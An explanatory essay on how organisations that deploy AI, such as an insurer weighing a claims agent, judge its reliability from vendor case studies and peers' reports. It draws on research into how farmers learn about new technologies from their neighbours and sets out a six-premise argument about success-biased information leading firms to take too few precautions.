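# How Firms That Deploy AI Learn How Reliable It Is and How It Fails

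## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence, including hospitals, insurers, law firms and public agencies, buy or license it from other companies. They must then judge for themselves how often it will fail, in what ways and with what consequences. They rely on what the seller shows them, what other organisations say and whatever trials they can afford to run. Economists have long studied a similar problem in farming, where growers decide whether to try an unfamiliar seed or fertiliser partly on what dealers, government advisers or neighbours tell them. In both settings, it matters whether such information makes a technology look better than it is, and whether people who rely on it then take too few precautions.

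Suppose a mid-sized insurer with a backlog of claims is deciding whether to let an AI agent settle the small ones, such as those for cracked windscreens, soaked carpets and stolen bicycles. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can act through other software. The insurer's agent would read each claim, check it against the policy and order the payment. The vendor has sent three case studies of satisfied customers, and a competitor has announced that it uses something similar. The insurer has also run a four-week trial during a quiet spring, in which the agent handled a few hundred claims and nothing alarming happened.

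One real example of such a customer story comes from Microsoft (2026), which reports that the German insurer DOMCURA now pays qualifying claims in about ten minutes and has cut operating costs by 50%. The story gives no figure for claims that the system wrongly paid or refused. A competitor's announcement might resemble the one from the American insurer Travelers, covered in Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Travelers uses an assistant built with OpenAI's technology to answer calls from customers reporting car damage, and likens its service to that of a live agent. The managers cannot learn from such documents how many other insurers tried a similar agent and quietly dropped it, or why. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the managers'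 sector highly vulnerable to safety failures in AI systems.

### Developers, vendors and deployers

A developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. A vendor sells an AI product, whether or not it developed it. The insurer is a deployer, meaning a firm, hospital, agency or other body that puts an AI system built by someone else to use in its own work. The European Union's AI Act defines deployers more broadly, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as any body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal life, whoever built it.

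One company can hold several of these roles. With help from a Microsoft partner, DOMCURA built its claims platform on language models that OpenAI developed and Microsoft sells. It uses the platform on its own claims and now also offers it to other insurers. An insurer that asked DOMCURA how well the platform works would be asking a company that is both a satisfied user and the seller.

Each party in this chain knows only part of how the system fails. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but don't know how customers will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Daily users know best what they use the system for, but may never hear of a weakness that the developer found long before.

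### Reliability, failure modes and precaution

Reliability is the probability that a system does a stated task without failure under stated conditions. This is close to the usual engineering definition. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, adopts an international standard's definition, which also specifies how long the system must keep working.

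Suppose the vendor says its agent is 98% reliable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that such a claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and documented evidence, which they draw as the corners of a triangle. If any of the three is missing, the figure for the same agent can change.

The agent's measured reliability depends on how failure is defined. It might settle 830 of 1,000 claims correctly, pass 150 to a human because something was unclear, and pay 20 wrongly. If handing a claim to a human counts as success, the agent is 98% reliable. If it counts as failure, because the insurer bought the agent to save that labour, the figure is 83%. Pan and colleagues would count it as success, since they want a system that notices a gap in its own reasoning to stop or ask for help. But their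 definition of failure covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. If the agent opened records it had no permission to read in 30 of the 830 correct settlements, those settlements would also count as failures, and its reliability would be 95%.

Operating conditions matter just as much. Suppose the agent handles 99% of everyday claims properly but only 80% of claims after a hailstorm, when photographs are poor and several policies cover the same roof. In a month without storm claims, its success rate would be 99%. In a month when storm damage made up 40% of claims, the rate would fall to about 91%, even though nobody had changed the agent. NIST therefore wants accuracy figures to come with test cases that represent the expected use. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider helps define that use, because a system's "intended purpose" includes the conditions of use that the provider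 specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials.

A count of failures is of little use without a count of opportunities to fail, because four bad payments could come from forty claims or forty thousand. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Their records cover 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, at four companies. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Evidence also goes out of date. When a vendor replaces the model or the insurer rewrites the agent's instructions, someone has to retest whatever the change affects, because the old results came from a different system.

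Even a percentage with all of this attached is an average, which leaves out a lot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of agents into consistency (whether the same task comes out the same way each time), robustness (whether performance holds up when wording, data formats or tools vary), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its record) and safety (how bad the failures are). To measure consistency in outcomes, the paper takes the share p of repeated runs that succeed on each task, then averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in half its runs.

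Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time on ten equally common types of claim and still differ in consistency. One settles nine types perfectly and always gets the tenth wrong, so it scores 1. The other fails at random one time in ten on every type, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The insurer can send the first agent's problem type to its staff and let the rest through, but it can't tell which of the second agent's payments to check. Severity needs separate treatment. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does, and they keep the result out of their overall score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look respectable.

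A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong. For example, an agent may invent a policy clause, rely on an outdated price list, or act beyond its instructions because someone gave it wider permissions than the job required. A safeguard against one failure mode may not protect against another. A cap on payments limits the damage from an overpayment but does nothing for a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

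Such a cap is a precaution, meaning any costly step that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. Testing, human review and a way to reverse what the agent has done are also precautions. Insurers already differ in how much precaution they take. DOMCURA lets its system settle qualifying claims on its own. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes AI agents that only make recommendations, while a claims professional makes every payout decision. Whether that review is worth the staff time depends on how often the agents would have been wrong and what the errors would have cost, and a new deployer doesn't know either.

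*READY or Not* (2026), from the company Scale AI and two academic partners, offers a way to find out. The deployer sets a required level of reliability, and the procedure measures the combined reliability and cost of the agent and its human overseers under various oversight arrangements. It then selects the cheapest arrangement that meets the target and checks it on cases held back for the purpose. The insurer has case studies and four quiet weeks, but no measurements of this kind.

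### Agricultural extension and social learning

Agricultural extension is the business of bringing tested farming knowledge to farmers through advisers, demonstrations and training. When Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, reviewed the field, it employed nearly a million people, more than 90% of them in developing economies. Some services send advice down from ministries through visiting agents. Others, as J-PAL's *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity* (2023) describes, work from the bottom up, through farmer field schools or through farmers who teach their peers. The agents can meet only a small fraction of their clients, and Anderson and Feder note that they often choose larger, better-equipped and more innovative farmers, who are likely to get better results. Their recommendations, J-PAL adds, often rest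 on controlled test plots unlike the fields where farmers will apply them. An extension agent beside a demonstration plot is in something like the position of a vendor with a case study, with the difference that most have no product to sell. (Some do earn commissions on the supplies they promote.)

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review, separates three ways people form beliefs from others: watching what they do, watching the results, and talking to them. A farmer who sees pineapples planted in the next field learns that a neighbour thought them worth planting, but has to see the harvest to learn how they turned out. Rival insurers who read the Travelers announcement have likewise seen only the decision and not its results.

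One reason economists have studied farmers so closely is that so many of them make comparable choices. FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world’s food* (2021) puts the number of family farms at more than 608 million, and five of every six farms in the world are smaller than two hectares. Researchers can therefore observe thousands of separate decisions about one seed or one fertiliser. They can also give information to randomly chosen farmers and compare their results with those of the others. J-PAL's review draws on 41 such evaluations.

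Farmers are also uncertain how well the technology will work on their own land. Soil, elevation and microclimate vary within a single district, so a good result on one plot is an imperfect guide to the next. The *Galbraith Forum Lecture* (2016), on why farmers do or do not adopt new technology, contrasts farming with education, where a family chooses a school and then relies on the teachers. A farmer makes many decisions with little advice, so slow learning and mistakes are to be expected.

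Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, point out that a new farming method has to be adapted to local circumstances, and that when many people in similar circumstances adopt it, they can learn its characteristics from one another. Proving that they do is harder, because neighbours who change their fertiliser in the same month may simply have had the same rain. Conley and Udry therefore asked pineapple growers in Ghana whom they talked to about farming, and recorded what each of them planted, when, and with what result. No one has comparable data on insurers, and an insurer cannot see a rival's log of wrongly paid claims the way a farmer can see a neighbour's failed crop.

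### The argument in six premises

The worry about the insurer rests on six claims, and any of them could turn out false while the others hold.

1. Deployers rely heavily on others' examples. In judging how reliable an AI system is, they give much of the weight to vendors' cases and to what other firms say and do, because testing a system properly themselves is slow and expensive.

2. Those examples over-represent success. A deployment that went well is more likely to reach the insurer than one that went badly, so the information is success-biased. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Each of the vendor's three case studies may be accurate in every line and still be a curated example, a case chosen for display by someone with an interest in how it looks.

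3. Deployers do not allow enough for this. An insurer that understood how the vendor had picked its cases could mark them down accordingly. The premise is that deployers mark them down too little, and treat the cases they see more or less as a random sample of all cases, an error known as selection neglect. They needn't be wholly naive for the premise to hold. A partial correction still leaves them too optimistic.

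4. Differences between sites and limited own experience leave the error standing. Other firms' results come from other claims, other policies and other staff, so they are a poor check on what the agent will do at this insurer. Its own use of the agent, meanwhile, turns up too few recognised failures to put the belief right. This premise concerns why the optimism lasts, whatever first produced it.

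5. Optimism reduces precaution. A deployer that overrates an agent's reliability will test it less, review fewer of its decisions and spend less on ways to undo them. The result is under-precaution: less precaution than someone would choose who knew the true risk and counted all the harm, including harm to policyholders. A perfectly informed insurer might also take too little care if its customers bore most of the losses. The premise covers only the shortfall that comes from the mistaken belief.

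6. Better failure information would improve conduct. If deployers had a fair account of how often systems like theirs fail, in which ways and under what conditions, they would choose precautions better suited to the risk. For the insurer that might mean a human check on storm claims and none on windscreens. The premise requires that deployers receive such information, believe it and act on it, and that it does not merely frighten them away from systems that would have served them well.

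## How farmers learn from neighbours who succeed and neighbours who give up

In 1990 fewer than one in ten farmers in three villages of southern Ghana grew pineapples. By 1997 nearly half did, and exporters were flying the fruit to Europe. Pineapples needed fertiliser, which nobody in the villages used on the traditional mix of maize and cassava, and growers disagreed about how much to apply. The agriculture ministry recommended more than ten times what the average grower applied. Conley and Udry wanted to know whether the growers were learning the right amount from one another.

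### Who asks whom

Interviewers visited 180 households every six weeks for two years. To find out who learned from whom, they gave each farmer the names of seven others in the same village, picked at random from the sample, and asked, "Have you ever gone to ___ for advice about your farm?" If either farmer in a pair said yes, the researchers counted the two as information neighbours. The median farmer had two information neighbours, though the true number was surely higher, because no farmer was asked about everyone in the village. Some of these neighbours farmed close by, and others farmed on the far side of the village.

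That distance helped Conley and Udry tell learning from shared weather, because growing conditions can differ from one side of a village to the other. The timing of harvests helped too. Growers in the area plant pineapples all year, and the fruit takes about thirty weeks to mature after the last fertiliser goes on, so between two of a grower's own plantings one adviser's harvest might come in while another's was still in the ground. Conley and Udry could then check whether the grower's next choice of fertiliser followed the results of the harvests that had come in. To account for shared growing conditions, they allowed for what everyone within a kilometre was doing at about the same time, and they counted whatever the advisers' results added to the prediction as learning.

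Behind the test is a simple model of profit, π:

π = w(f(x) + ε) − x

Here x is spending on fertiliser, w is growing conditions, ε is luck, and f(x) is how productive that amount of fertiliser is. Farmers can see w and are trying to learn f. A farmer who sees a neighbour's profit can add back x and divide by w to get f(x) + ε, the true productivity plus luck. The farmer then raises the estimate for that amount of fertiliser if the result is better than expected, and lowers it if the result is worse. In the model, experienced farmers revise their estimates less, and farmers learn nothing from a harvest about amounts that nobody used on that plot. Farmers described their own learning in much the same way.

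Suppose a grower who spends two cedis (Ghana's currency) a plant on fertiliser expects a profit of ten, and an adviser who spent the same makes only four in ordinary weather. The grower should expect less from spending two cedis and be more willing to change. Someone who used no fertiliser and saw the same harvest would have more reason to keep using none. Since the researchers could not observe expectations, they used the median profit on nearby plots, at around the same time, where farmers had made a similar choice about fertiliser. They counted a profit above that median as good news and one below it as bad.

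### What growers did with the news

The raw figures suggest that bad news influenced whether growers kept using fertiliser. In 29 cases, a grower who had used fertiliser on one planting used it again on the next, and on average only 0.7% of the plots these growers had observed gave bad news about it. In the 17 cases where the grower stopped, the average was 12.5%.

The pattern held after accounting for weather, wealth, clan and church. The median chance that a grower would switch between using no fertiliser and using some was 13%. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad news about the grower's previous choice raised that chance by 59 percentage points. Bad news about the other choice lowered it by 8 points. The estimated effects of good news in this test were small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

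Good news affected how much fertiliser growers used. They tended to use more after an adviser did surprisingly well with more, and less after one did surprisingly well with less. A one-standard-deviation change in the researchers' index of good news changed spending by about four cedis a plant, which was more than the median fertiliser user's entire spending per plant.

Newcomers accounted for nearly all of this. Growers who had taken up pineapples in 1994 or later responded strongly to others' successes, while those who had started earlier showed no sign of responding. Growers followed experienced growers and people about as wealthy as themselves, but showed no detectable response to novices or to people much richer or poorer. Having the same type of soil made no clear difference, which is a little surprising given how much soil matters to a crop.

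The 59-point figure is a rough estimate. It comes from 107 observed changes by 47 farmers, few of whom had seen much bad news. All of them had already adopted pineapples, and early adopters may be unusually willing to learn from others. But a check by Conley and Udry supports the basic finding. They applied the same test to the labour farmers put into growing maize and cassava together. Farmers in these villages had done this since cocoa declined in the 1930s, so they should have had nothing left to learn about it, and advisers' successes had virtually no effect. When the researchers replaced the advisers with farmers who had nearby plots, the test showed a large, statistically significant effect, produced entirely by shared growing conditions. A researcher who knew only where the plots were might have mistaken that effect for learning.

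Learning from neighbours did not always lead growers to the right choice. Some cut their fertiliser after an adviser had done well with little or none, though the adviser could have just been lucky. Conley and Udry think most of these growers were mistaken, partly because virtually every pineapple grower was using fertiliser when the two researchers returned some years later. Profits grew by an average of 122 cedis a plant among growers who moved towards high fertiliser use after good news about it, and by 62 among those who moved towards low use.

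### Whether to adopt and how to use

Before deciding how much fertiliser to buy, someone who has never grown pineapples has to decide whether to grow them at all. Vesall Nourani, an economist then finishing a doctorate at Cornell, studied that decision in the same Ghanaian villages and summarised the results in a World Bank blog post. Nourani separates learning whether to adopt a crop from learning how to farm it. A farmer can form a view on whether pineapples are profitable with fairly little effort, but learning to grow them well takes a lot, which makes sense only for someone who already thinks they are profitable.

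Most earlier researchers assumed the new crop was better than the old one and studied what kept people from adopting it. They paid little attention to disadoption, or giving up a technology after using it. In the 1990s some of the Ghanaian growers gave up pineapple. Because pineapple is a perennial, they had to dig up plants they had worked hard to establish, and the whole village could see them do it.

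The data, which other researchers collected in 2009, record when each household started and stopped growing pineapples, and distinguish close friends from more distant acquaintances. Nourani expected acquaintances to matter more for the decision whether to adopt. Close friends talk about their crops every year, so a farmer already knows how badly a friend's crop was going before the friend gives up, but learns something new when an acquaintance does.

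The estimates fit that account. When the share of a farmer's distant acquaintances who had given up pineapples rose from zero to 10%, the farmer's chance of adopting them in a given year fell by nearly half (from 10% to about 5%, for example). Acquaintances who took up the crop had a smaller effect. Among close friends, neither share made a difference, but an increase in the number who had ever grown pineapples went with a 6% higher chance of adoption on average. This effect appeared only in years when pineapples were likely to be profitable. It remained when Nourani counted only friends who had since given up, which suggests that people who had abandoned the crop could still teach a friend how to grow it.

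These results are observational, since farmers were not randomly assigned acquaintances who failed. If an exporter stopped buying from one part of a village, some growers there would quit and others would never start, without either group learning from the other. The absence of a similar effect among close friends is some evidence against this explanation, since a local shock should have affected them too.

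Experiments elsewhere have found a similar discouraging effect. *Prices, peers, and perceptions (P3)*, the protocol for a study of cleaner cookstoves in Ghana, describes a trial in Bangladesh in which Miller and Mobarak offered improved stoves first to randomly selected households and then to those households' social contacts. Ties to the first group made people less likely to take a stove. Miller and Mobarak attribute this to people expecting too much of the stoves and then hearing from early users that they were disappointing. Kremer and Miguel had explained a similar result for deworming drugs in Kenya the same way. According to the protocol, apparently neither study measured what people expected, so the link between disappointing news and lower expectations is an inference.

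Nourani warns that an early attempt can fail for reasons peculiar to one farm or one bad year, and if everyone then avoids the crop, nobody will find out that it would have been profitable. Evidence that farmers respond to failures therefore doesn't show that they respond by the right amount.

### Waiting for someone else to try

*Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) followed rural Indian households as they took up the high-yielding seeds that spread across Asia during the Green Revolution. Not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to adoption. Farmers' profits from the seeds rose with their own experience and with their neighbours' experience. But when deciding whether to adopt, farmers did not fully take into account the benefits to their neighbours, known as learning spillovers. A household that tries a seed and loses half its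 crop bears the whole loss, while everyone who hears about it learns from it, so households will experiment less than would be best for the village.

Farmers may also try a new crop too late. In *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) studied farmers who had the chance to plant sunflowers, which were new to their area. Farmers were more likely to plant sunflowers if they had more adopters among family and friends, but beyond a certain number, each additional adopter made planting less likely. Strategic delay would explain this inverted U. A farmer who knows a few people experimenting learns from them and joins in, but one who knows many can do better by letting them experiment for another season and copying whatever works.

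*Neighbours and Extension Agents in Ethiopia* (Krishnan and Patnam, 2013) compares what farmers learned from neighbours with what they learned from government advisers. It uses surveys of 954 households from 1999, 2004 and 2009, and defines each farmer's neighbours as the five nearest households within a kilometre. Since neighbours might adopt a seed together because the same shop stocked it, the paper controls for differences between villages and uses the behaviour of the neighbours' own neighbours, who should affect a farmer only through the farmer's neighbours.

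In 1999, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of neighbours using improved seed (22 percentage points) raised a farmer's own chance of using it by 11 points. A one-standard-deviation rise in visits from extension agents (1.3 visits) raised it by about 4 points. The government then expanded the service from an average of 0.3 visits to 5.5. By 2009, each visit had a tenth of its earlier effect on seed use, while the influence of neighbours was about the same as before. One possible reason for the drop is that agents had at first visited the farmers most likely to adopt.

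Those figures cover what neighbours planted but show little about how farmers judged the harvest. In *Social learning and the acquisition of information and knowledge*, Abdul Mumin and Goetz (2025) surveyed 500 farm households in northern Ghana and found that peers' experience with a technology mattered more than adoption alone.

But farmers do not always learn much from one another. In *Blue Spoons*, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and colleagues ran a large experiment in western Kenya to test whether a technology would spread faster if farmers met to share information or if the technology was more profitable. They found no support for either idea. A blue-painted kitchen spoon for measuring fertiliser did spread fast. The BASIS Assets and Market Access Innovation Lab (2017) reported that, in a trial of new maize hybrids, network effects were weaker in villages where farms differed more from one another.

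Many farmers in the Ethiopian surveys also gave up improved seed. Only 7.5% of those who used it in 1999 were using it in 2009, even though the share of all farmers using it rose slightly, from 18% to 23%. Some may have been unable to get it, since supply was poor. But a farmer who goes back to local wheat still has a field of wheat, so a passer-by wouldn't notice the change. An uprooted pineapple field is much easier to notice. The contrast with the Ghanaian results suggests that failures influence other people's decisions when those people can see them, and that a technology can lose most of its early users without appearing to fail.

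### Where firms differ from farmers

Pineapple growers know a few other growers well enough to ask for advice, and can compare those growers' results with what they had expected. They can also see from the road when a neighbour has torn out the crop. The insurer with the backlog of small claims can't as easily find out how well claims agents work for other insurers, or whether another insurer has stopped using one.

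The most obvious difference between these farmers and firms that deploy AI is rivalry. A Ghanaian grower loses nothing by helping a neighbour, because a few more pineapples from the same village won't change the export price. Conley and Udry could therefore leave strategic silence out of their model. An insurer whose agent has wrongly refused several hundred claims has strong reasons to keep quiet. It might lose customers or face questions from its regulator, and a competitor who heard about the problem would avoid an expensive mistake. Competitors do sometimes share what they know, though. *It Takes Two*, a study of small garment makers in Ghana, discusses a positive correlation between competition and the sharing of technology among firm owners. Because the owners' networks and past dealings might explain that correlation, the study included an experiment that randomly varied whether makers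 were competing for orders. Many organisations that deploy AI are also not really rivals. Two public hospitals in different cities, for example, have about as little to lose from talking frankly as two pineapple growers do.

News about a claims agent also goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. A pineapple planted in 1998 was much the same as one planted in 1996, so a neighbour's old harvest was still worth knowing about, although farms change too (in 1999, 58% of the farmers in the Ethiopian survey said their yields were declining). If another insurer reports trouble with an agent, the vendor can always reply that it concerned the old version. Reports of success go out of date too, but the vendor has less reason to point that out. In Ghana, veteran farmers stopped reacting to their neighbours' successes, presumably because they had little left to learn about fertiliser. A firm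 that has used an AI agent for three years may feel just as experienced, even though it has had the current version for only a month.

The kind of failure matters even more. Growers learn their profit at every harvest, so two or three advisers can supply a useful amount of evidence within a couple of years. Many AI failures also show up quickly. If an agent keeps misreading photographs of cracked windscreens, its users will soon find out, and the evidence from farming carries over fairly well. It carries over less well to rare and severe failures. Suppose one insurer in fifty has a disastrous error with its claims agent each year, and that these disasters are independent. An insurer in touch with two others would have a 96% chance of seeing neither suffer one that year. Even with twenty contacts who disclosed everything, it would have a 67% chance of hearing about no disasters.

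In the meantime the lucky firms would look like models to follow. One insurer might stop having staff check the agent's payments, save their wages and get through the year without trouble. Other insurers could then copy it, as neighbours might copy the pineapple grower who left out the fertiliser and had a good harvest. They would also find the mistake harder to discover than a grower would, because an insurer that wrongly gives up checking may do well for years, while the loss from wrongly giving up fertiliser can show in the next harvest.

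The Ghanaian villages had no real counterpart to the AI vendor. When Conley and Udry asked growers open-ended questions about where they got their information, none mentioned the exporters who bought their fruit, though exporters might have been expected to offer growing advice. Growers could also look at a neighbour's field without anyone's permission. An insurer learns much of what it knows about competitors' results through the vendor, which knows which customers have left but has little reason to introduce them. Outsiders are unlikely to notice when a competitor stops using the agent, because the software is simply switched off and claims go back to staff. Yet if the close friends in Nourani's study are any guide, the former users missing from a list of satisfied customers may have some of the most useful knowledge. They can say what the agent got wrong and what they tried before giving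 up.

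## What firms hear about AI from vendors and competitors

Suppose the vendor has sold its claims agent to a hundred insurers. Ten are happy with it, sixty have noticed no clear benefit and thirty have stopped using it. The vendor asks three of the happy ones to take part in case studies. The chance of picking three happy customers at random would have been less than one in a thousand. But because the vendor chooses its examples, it could send the same three stories whether it had three happy customers or ninety-seven. An insurer reading them can safely conclude only that at least three customers were happy.

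### Who chooses what a deployer sees

The vendor and the customer both have to cooperate on a customer story. The vendor wants to sell the product, and few managers would let their company be named in an account of a project that went badly. Microsoft's story about DOMCURA, for example, leaves out the error rate.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, look more objective. Outsiders write many of them, but developers choose which scores to include in their announcements. Developers also publish system cards, long documents that accompany new models and report tests of their abilities and safety. These often describe failures in some detail, so an insurer could learn more from one than from a customer story. But system cards cover the model, and the insurer is buying a vendor's product built on that model, with its own instructions and access to the payment system.

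Consultants may know about failures that their clients have never made public, but they usually owe those clients confidentiality, and many earn their fees by installing AI. At trade events, the people who volunteer to speak tend to have a success to present.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Innovation Race* that a competitor may publicise a new technology to impress customers and investors, or hide it to keep an edge over rivals. They think news of adoption therefore often travels informally, through board members and business owners who know one another. Neither motive gives a firm a reason to announce that its new system didn't work.

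Some organisations that warn about AI risks also sell services for managing them. BSI, a British standards body, sells certification and training for this purpose. Its *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) combines an AI-assisted analysis of more than 100 multinationals' annual reports with two polls of over 850 business leaders, and warns that many firms are heading for serious failures in how they govern AI. BSI's head of AI market development wrote the foreword to its later report on AI accountability (2026). The warnings may be right, but an insurer should consider BSI's commercial interest in them, as it would a vendor's interest in its own case studies. Counts of firms that have had an "AI failure" also depend on whether they include minor errors, such as a badly worded email.

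### What surveys of ordinary firms find

DOMCURA may well have halved its operating costs, but the average firm that uses AI hasn't seen gains that large. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed surveys of around 6,000 firms in twelve countries. They estimated productivity from the changes in turnover and employment that firms reported, and found no statistically significant difference on average between firms that used AI and firms that didn't. Users did better in information technology and in research and development.

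*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI. A simple comparison of users and non-users could therefore easily have made AI look better than it is. The weak result in the euro area may be partly explained by how lightly most firms use AI. About 70% use it in some way, but only 7% describe their use as significant.

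Other surveys are more encouraging. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, who reported productivity gains from AI that varied by sector. The executives estimated these gains themselves, and some of them will have approved the spending on AI. Still, executives in a broad survey have less reason to exaggerate than customers whom a vendor has picked for a case study.

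Neither result is much evidence of how reliable the AI is. An insurer could save money with an agent that makes frequent small mistakes, or lose money on one that makes hardly any because it passes every difficult claim to a human. The surveys do show that impressive results are not typical of firms as a whole, which is to be expected if premise 2 is true. Testing the premise properly would require comparing a vendor's published cases with the results of all its customers, including those who left.

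### An advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, makes software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over allegations that Pieces had made deceptive claims about its software's accuracy and safety. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software.

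Texas thought the advertised rate was probably inaccurate, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately. The settlement did not resolve that disagreement.

A rate that low is hard to establish. If it refers to whole summaries, a reviewer would need to check about 300,000 at random and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check.

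To calculate an error rate, the company would still have had to find the errors. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system selected random summaries, a second AI system checked them against medical records, and a physician examined the ones it flagged. If the advertised rate came from this process, it left out every severe error that the second system missed. If that system caught only half of them, the true rate would be twice the advertised one.

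Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, but it must define such metrics in its future marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye says the company can instead have a third party substantiate the figures. The agreement runs for five years and also covers disclosure of known risks and limitations, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one year at the company's request.

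These terms would give a hospital some of what Pan and colleagues consider necessary for any reliability claim: a definition of failure and evidence for the number. But they apply only to a vendor that has settled with Texas. An advertised rate gives customers and regulators something to check, whereas a vendor that cites only satisfied customers makes no checkable claim about how often its product fails. Other vendors could reasonably conclude from the case that it is safer not to publish a rate.

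### One attempt or several

An accurate score can still mislead a deployer if it counts only one attempt at each task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, to show whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

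The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and different versions of the same task, their average fell to 85.8%.

A score based on one attempt per question doesn't show how consistent a model will be over repeated attempts. A model that scores 97% because it always fails the same 3% of questions will get the rest right every time. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt, it will get only about 89% of them right four times in a row, because 0.97⁴ is roughly 0.885. An insurer's agent that had to complete ten steps to settle a claim, with the same independent 3% chance of failure at each, would complete all ten only about 74% of the time.

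Scoring an AI system on the best of several attempts makes sense for some work. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer loses little if the first three are wrong. But an insurer that pays claims based on the first answer needs to know how often that answer is right, and whether the same claim would get a different answer an hour later.

The exam's writers deliberately chose questions that models get wrong, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. A score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model will fail at ordinary simple tasks. They also left out tools and long tasks, so the results describe models answering single questions, not complete agents.

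The pattern of errors may be more useful to the insurer than the scores. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. An insurer whose agent reads photographs of cracked windscreens has good reason to test first how well the agent reads them.

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reported that Google's researchers ran the exam and a rival company's model scored highest, at 92.4%. This is some reassurance that the researchers didn't design the exam to flatter Google's products. It also shows that a developer will sometimes publish unflattering results, including about itself.

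### Three experiments on what firms believe

The selection of examples matters only if deployers pay attention to them (premise 1). Economists have run three large experiments in which they gave randomly chosen firms information about AI and compared them with firms that received none. But they have not measured how much an insurer trusts a vendor's case studies when it estimates how often an agent will fail.

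Menkhoff (2024) registered the first of these in *Firms' AI Adoption*, with a plan to run it in June 2024 with about 6,000 German firms. One group would hear about recent studies that found substantial productivity gains from generative AI. Another would learn how widely firms in its industry had adopted AI, according to a survey from the previous year. A third would receive no information.

*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information raised firms' estimates of how much AI could improve productivity. It also made firms more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. News about competitors led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, and made those that didn't yet use it more optimistic about their business.

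The estimates rose among both initially optimistic and sceptical firms, and firms were no more certain of their estimates afterwards. This is a little worrying for premise 1, because a firm can become more hopeful about a technology, and more likely to buy it, without feeling any surer how well the technology will work. But a firm that remains uncertain also has a reason to run its own tests.

Cullen and colleagues ran the second experiment in a 2025 Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions. Each firm estimated what share of similar companies used AI or robots. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a figure for their own sector and size, calculated from the previous year's survey.

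On average, firms underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points. The researchers took this figure from the firms that received no information, because most of the others could change their first answer after seeing the correct one, and some apparently did. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to be using these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of firms that planned to use robots themselves from 37.6% to 44.3%.

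Firms' plans to use AI hardly changed. The share planning to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest increases. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may be more cautious about copying one another's use of AI because many adopters are still experimenting with it.

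The third experiment did find an effect on firms' plans to invest in AI. *Innovation without borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues) used a European Central Bank survey of 3,316 firms in twelve countries from the last quarter of 2025. Interviewers told half of the firms what share of similar companies had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. They then asked every firm what share of its investment over the next year would go to AI. The average was 10.13% among firms that had heard the figures and 8.33% among those that hadn't.

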